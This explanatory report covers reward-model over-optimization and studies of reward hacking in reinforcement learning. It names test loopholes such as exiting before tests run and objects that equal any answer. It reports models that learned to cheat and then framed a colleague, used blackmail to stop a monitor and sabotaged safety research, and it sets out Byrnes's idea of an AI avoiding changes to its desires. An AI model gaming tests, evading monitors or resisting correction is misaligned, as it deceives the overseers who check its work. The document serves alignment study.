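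A reward model can correctly predict every comparison in its training data and still mislead. Suppose the true quality of an answer x hundred words long is 6x − x², which rises until 300 words, then falls, returning to 0 at 600. If people compare only answers of up to 200 words, the longer one always wins. A reward model that adds a point for every hundred words will predict all those choices correctly, but a language model trained on its scores will keep lengthening its answers past 300 words. A few comparisons between answers of 300 and 500 words would reveal the mistake, but nobody could have collected them from a model that never wrote such long answers.

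Reward models can wrongly favor features other than length. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

Updating the reward model causes a smaller problem if a critic guides the training, because the critic learned its value estimates from the old scores and they are now out of date too. Christiano and colleagues preferred policy-gradient methods partly because they expected them to work better with a changing reward.

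### Over-optimization curves

Over-optimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls. Measuring it takes a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, whose preferences they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on these labels, and then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models.

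They measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two models give every answer the same probability. With d as the square root of this divergence, true quality followed

R = d(a − bd)

when they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score, and

R = d(a − b log d)

when they used reinforcement learning. Here a describes the early gain and b how quickly it turns into a loss, and each method has its own values. In the table below, a is 1 and b is 0.25, which are round numbers chosen for illustration.

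| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models performed little better than chance.

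Random error in the scores can explain why the gain is smaller than it appears. If true quality and the errors both follow bell curves with the same spread, an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better than average. But such errors would never make quality fall as the score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, as in the length example.

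They also tried penalizing the language model for moving away from its starting point. In their tests, the penalty worked like stopping training early, and did not improve the quality the model reached at a given distance from that point. They warned that this result might depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues' formula implies that if engineers cover the same total distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the final quality rises by b × d × log k. Going from one reward model to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage, which they did not test.

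### Fixed and updated reward models in 2025 and 2026

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by training a language model of 9 billion weights in four ways. The first method collected all its comparisons from the original model, as in the Pong experiment. The second trained a new reward model after every 25,600 comparisons, and the third updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64. The fourth did the same as the third but also kept a hundred versions of the reward model's final layers, and collected comparisons of the two answers on which those versions disagreed most.

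All the methods that updated the reward model did better than the one that kept it fixed. The fourth method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the fixed model's results with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at a million comparisons, but this extrapolates well beyond their data.

With constant updating, earlier versions improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive amount to every training signal, so the tenfold saving reflects several changes, not only a more up-to-date reward model. A larger reward model replaced the human judges in both training and the final test. The experiment therefore shows that updating helps a learner when the judge's standards never change, and real people may be less consistent.

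Other researchers try to update the reward model without asking for more judgements. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to old comparisons of answers that the language model has become more likely to produce. An answer that was 1 per cent likely before training and is 10 per cent likely now gets ten times the weight. This makes better use of old data, but it could not correct the reward model in the length example, because no comparison there includes an answer of more than 200 words.

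*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a shift in the field towards training the reward model and the language model together. Its own method adjusts the reward model at each step using the language model's latest answers. Without new human judgements, though, such a method cannot directly detect that people dislike a new kind of answer.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, return to Gao's curves and ask how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence, σ the standard deviation of answer quality, and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. In their model, the gain cannot be more than

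σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Beyond a certain distance from the original model, moving further achieves nothing without more comparisons, and that distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If p is 1, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit by 37 per cent, from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

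Their experiments broadly agree. They used a gold model with 70 billion weights and smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak quality, compared with 80.3 per cent for the square root of M. But log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the data hardly distinguish it from its square root. Aouad and colleagues also only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model, without training one.

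Their formula levels off, whereas Gao's curves fall. The ideal learner in the theory gives an average score to any answer it has no information about, so it doesn't favor strange answers. A trained network may give a strange answer a very high score. Full over-optimization, in which the curve falls, therefore requires unjustified high scores as well as limited data.

### How rewarded cheating spreads

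Engineers can reward a language model for writing code that passes automatic tests, without using a reward model. But tests have loopholes. For example, a program can shut itself down before the tests run, or return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. Exploiting such loopholes is called reward hacking.

In late 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that language models that learned to exploit loopholes in coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the Anthropic experiment. Some models were given instructions that described the loopholes, while others learned about them beforehand from made-up articles and blog posts. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement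 learning on coding tasks where the loopholes worked, and tested them in other situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) says the misbehaviour included sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the study with four openly available models. When the instructions described the loopholes, all four learned to cheat in most of the training settings tried. When knowledge of the loopholes came only from made-up documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models did not. The table shows how often, in percent, the Olmo models misbehaved after learning to cheat.

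| Model and run | Average over all tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8 | 65 | 4 |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0 | 39 | 10 |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3 | 25 | 9 |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |

In the first of these two tests, the model works as a trading assistant and can invent an offence by a human colleague to gain more influence. In the second, it can use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would detect misbehaviour.

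Cheating spread to other kinds of misbehavior, but unevenly. Most of the increase came from the test about framing a colleague, and the models seldom gave harmful answers to general questions. The smaller Olmo model became slightly worse even when the researchers trained it the same way with the loopholes closed, so cheating may not explain all of its increase in misbehavior. In another version, which combined the documents with the instructions, the largest model learned to cheat but misbehaved less than before.

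### Changing the instruction during training

MacDiarmid and colleagues largely prevented the spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned.

Jose and Stastny tested the special instruction on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, using 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong so that honest solutions would fail. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. They also became more misaligned on other tests without the instruction, but with it they scored close to models that had never learned to cheat.

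Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from inoculation. They tried six instructions on the smaller Olmo model, and runs with inoculating instructions had the highest rates of misbehaviour on the two tests in the table. But they trained only one model per instruction, and they later suspected that one of their settings had limited the spread. Jose and Stastny trained five models per condition, so their result is stronger evidence, though it concerns a different and much larger model.

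One possible explanation is gradient overlap. In Golechha's first setting, the instructions described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. Rewarding a cheat there also rewards disobedience. If the instructions allow cheating, the same act is obedient, so the update should do less to strengthen rule-breaking in general.

Blocking suggests a second explanation. An instruction that permits cheating may make the model cheat early on and leave less for training to change, just as the noise left Kamin's rats little to learn about the light. In Golechha's runs, the models did learn to cheat soonest when instructed to. The first explanation predicts that the instruction changes which habits training strengthens, while the second predicts that it reduces how much the model changes overall. An experimenter could compare them by measuring how far the weights move in each condition.

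Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate a model before the training began. They gave it about 56,000 made-up documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards it spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view in debates and approved of its own cheating answers. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been given the documents. The four runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 on the researchers' misalignment scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without them (p = 0.008).

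A model's statements about an act are therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from being rewarded for that act. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents may have strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment that they were meant to break. The documents also taught the model how to cheat, so it started cheating earlier, which left more training time for the effects to spread. In a separate test, the researchers used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views previously unconnected to it. Models that learned to cheat then adopted those views, so documents can steer the spread when there is no existing association to overcome.

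### When the reward stops

Companies normally fix a language model's weights when they release it. The model can still respond to what a user writes, but neither unrewarded answers nor the passage of time changes the weights, so a habit of cheating does not extinguish or fade through disuse. A rat's habits cannot be fixed in this way, because the rat keeps learning during the test.

If training continues, the result depends on what replaces the old reward. Suppose engineers close a loophole so that cheating now earns 0, and the model cheats in all four of its answers to a question. Group relative policy optimization credits each answer by comparing its reward with the group's average, which is also 0, so every answer gets zero credit. The model doesn't learn to cheat less, however many such questions follow. A rat, by contrast, learns to press a lever less when the pellets stop coming. Golechha's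 training program skips groups of answers that give it nothing to learn from.

Reward weakens the habit only if some answers score higher than others, for example when one of the four is honest and correct. A penalty for moving away from the original model can weaken the habit without any reward, by pulling the model back towards its starting point. This resembles forgetting towards a default value, except that the default is a whole earlier model.

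A habit that has become rare can return quickly, depending on how rare it is. Suppose a model cheats with probability p, and cheating gets a reward of 1 while other answers get 0. In a simple version of policy-gradient training, each update raises the log-odds of cheating, log(p/(1 − p)), by p(1 − p) on average. Cheating then takes about 110 updates to reach 50 per cent if it starts at 1 in 100, and about 10,000 if it starts at 1 in 10,000.

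The same arithmetic applies when training removes a behaviour. If honest answers earn 1 and cheating earns 0, about 110 updates bring cheating down from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, and it takes nearly 10,000 more to reach 1 in 10,000. Training soon removes most of the visible cheating, then removes the rest very slowly because the model rarely produces an example to correct. If engineers stop when cheating looks rare, rewarding cheating later can restore it about as fast as training removed it.

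This resembles the rapid relearning of animals after extinction, but the log-odds of cheating are enough to explain it, without a protected memory of the first training. To show that a suppressed habit has survived in some other form, an experimenter would need to compare the model with a second one that cheats equally rarely but was never rewarded for cheating. If the first model learned to cheat again faster than the second learned to cheat, something besides the remaining probability must have survived.

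Golechha and colleagues saw a return of this kind, although they were not testing extinction. In several long runs, the models learned to cheat, their rewards collapsed to nearly zero, and then they learned to cheat again, more reliably than before. The loopholes worked throughout, so a missing reward did not cause the collapse, and the researchers cannot yet explain it.

Later training can also remove good behaviour. Jose and Stastny cite a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues, who gave models alignment training before the usual final stages and found that the benefits often did not last.

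The closest parallel to renewal would be a habit that disappears under one kind of prompt and reappears under another. Golechha and colleagues added 24 openings to the instructions of a model that had learned to cheat. Openings that mentioned an evaluation reduced its misbehaviour more than openings that asked it to behave well. The differences were small and came from only two models, but they are a reason to test a model under several kinds of prompt before concluding that a habit is gone. Unlike a rat, a model can be copied, so an experimenter can test the same weights in every context without one test affecting the next.

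Spontaneous recovery has no counterpart in a language model with fixed weights, because the same prompt gives the same answer probabilities a month later.

### Turner on reward and goals

These results do not show what a rewarded model wants, if it wants anything. Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment, argues that reward shapes behaviour and need not become the learner's goal. During the training described above, the training program uses the reward to adjust the language model's weights, making some answers more likely and others less likely, but the model does not receive the reward as an input. A model rewarded for passing tests might end up trying to pass tests, trying to please whoever set them, or just repeating a trick that worked.

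The inoculation result fits this reading well. Jose and Stastny's models earned reward for the same cheating with or without the special instruction, but those given the instruction behaved differently in other situations from those that weren't. If the models had simply learned to seek reward, the instruction should have made much less difference.

The reading is less useful for predicting which goal a model will acquire, because it is compatible with a very wide range of outcomes. A model need not come to aim at rewards, but it might if it can work out how its trainers assign them, and longer training would give it more opportunities to be rewarded for aiming at them.

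### Byrnes on stopping too early or too late

Steven Byrnes develops that last concern in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, which considers a hypothetical future AI that learns roughly as he thinks a brain does. One process learns facts about the world. Another, similar to temporal-difference learning, adjusts desires to match a built-in reward function. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda involves only the first process, whereas discovering that a new activity is pleasant involves the second.

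Byrnes argues that the second process, if it continues, brings the AI's desires ever closer to the reward function, including its mistakes. If human feedback is part of the reward, the AI may eventually learn to force people to give good feedback. Stopping the process early would prevent this, but the AI would be left with whatever desires it had at the time, and would have to apply them without further correction to situations and ideas it had never met in training. Byrnes has no solution, and thinks that switching off all such learning at a set time would be too crude.

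He does suggest that people may learn more selectively. In his account, the brain updates its ability to recognize other people's feelings only when people are present, so compassion for a distant stranger does not fade even though the stranger never appears. In terms of the update rule, the learning rate is 0 when no one is present, so the value cannot extinguish.

An AI might also limit the updates itself by avoiding experiences that would change its desires, just as Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted. He expects an AI with long-term aims to do this by default, since new desires could prevent it from achieving those aims. But he notes that the tendency is not inevitable, because people often welcome such changes as part of growing older and wiser.

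One objection is that more training does not always bring a learner closer to its reward function. An agent learns only from what it tries, and the policy-gradient example shows how slowly it learns about an action it rarely takes, so a flaw in the reward could go undiscovered for a very long time. Gao's curves support part of Byrnes's argument, since real quality rose and then fell as optimization continued. But they concern answers scored by a separate network, not an AI's desires, and Gao and colleagues could see the peak only because they had a gold model to measure against.

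### Wentworth and Lorell on estimates of one's own values

John Wentworth and David Lorell suggest that the human brain treats a person's values as something to learn about, using feelings of reward as evidence. People can therefore revise their estimates of their own values, and may discount a reward signal that seems to have another cause. For example, someone disgusted by the thought of eating ant larvae might decide that the disgust comes from a general aversion to insects and is weak evidence of what they value.

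The uncertainty formula from the start of the report can express this. Suppose a keen singer's uncertainty about the value of singing is 1, and the noise in the experience is also 1. The learning rate is then 1/2, so one joyless evening has a large effect. If the singer has flu, the noise might be 9, which lowers the learning rate to 1/10, and the same evening has little effect.

Wentworth and Lorell's claim is about how the brain models values, and it does not require the values themselves to be fixed. They can therefore accept the objection that values can change without anyone having been wrong about them. For example, a teenager who lives for one cause and an adult who lives for another may each have been right about their values at the time.

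A harder objection is that there may be no way to tell which signals to discount. A singer who enjoys singing less while ill with flu could conclude that flu hides the true value of singing, or that singing is valuable only in good health, and both conclusions fit every evening so far. This is less of a problem for a reward model, which also holds a revisable estimate of what someone values, because engineers can check the estimate by asking people to compare another pair of answers.
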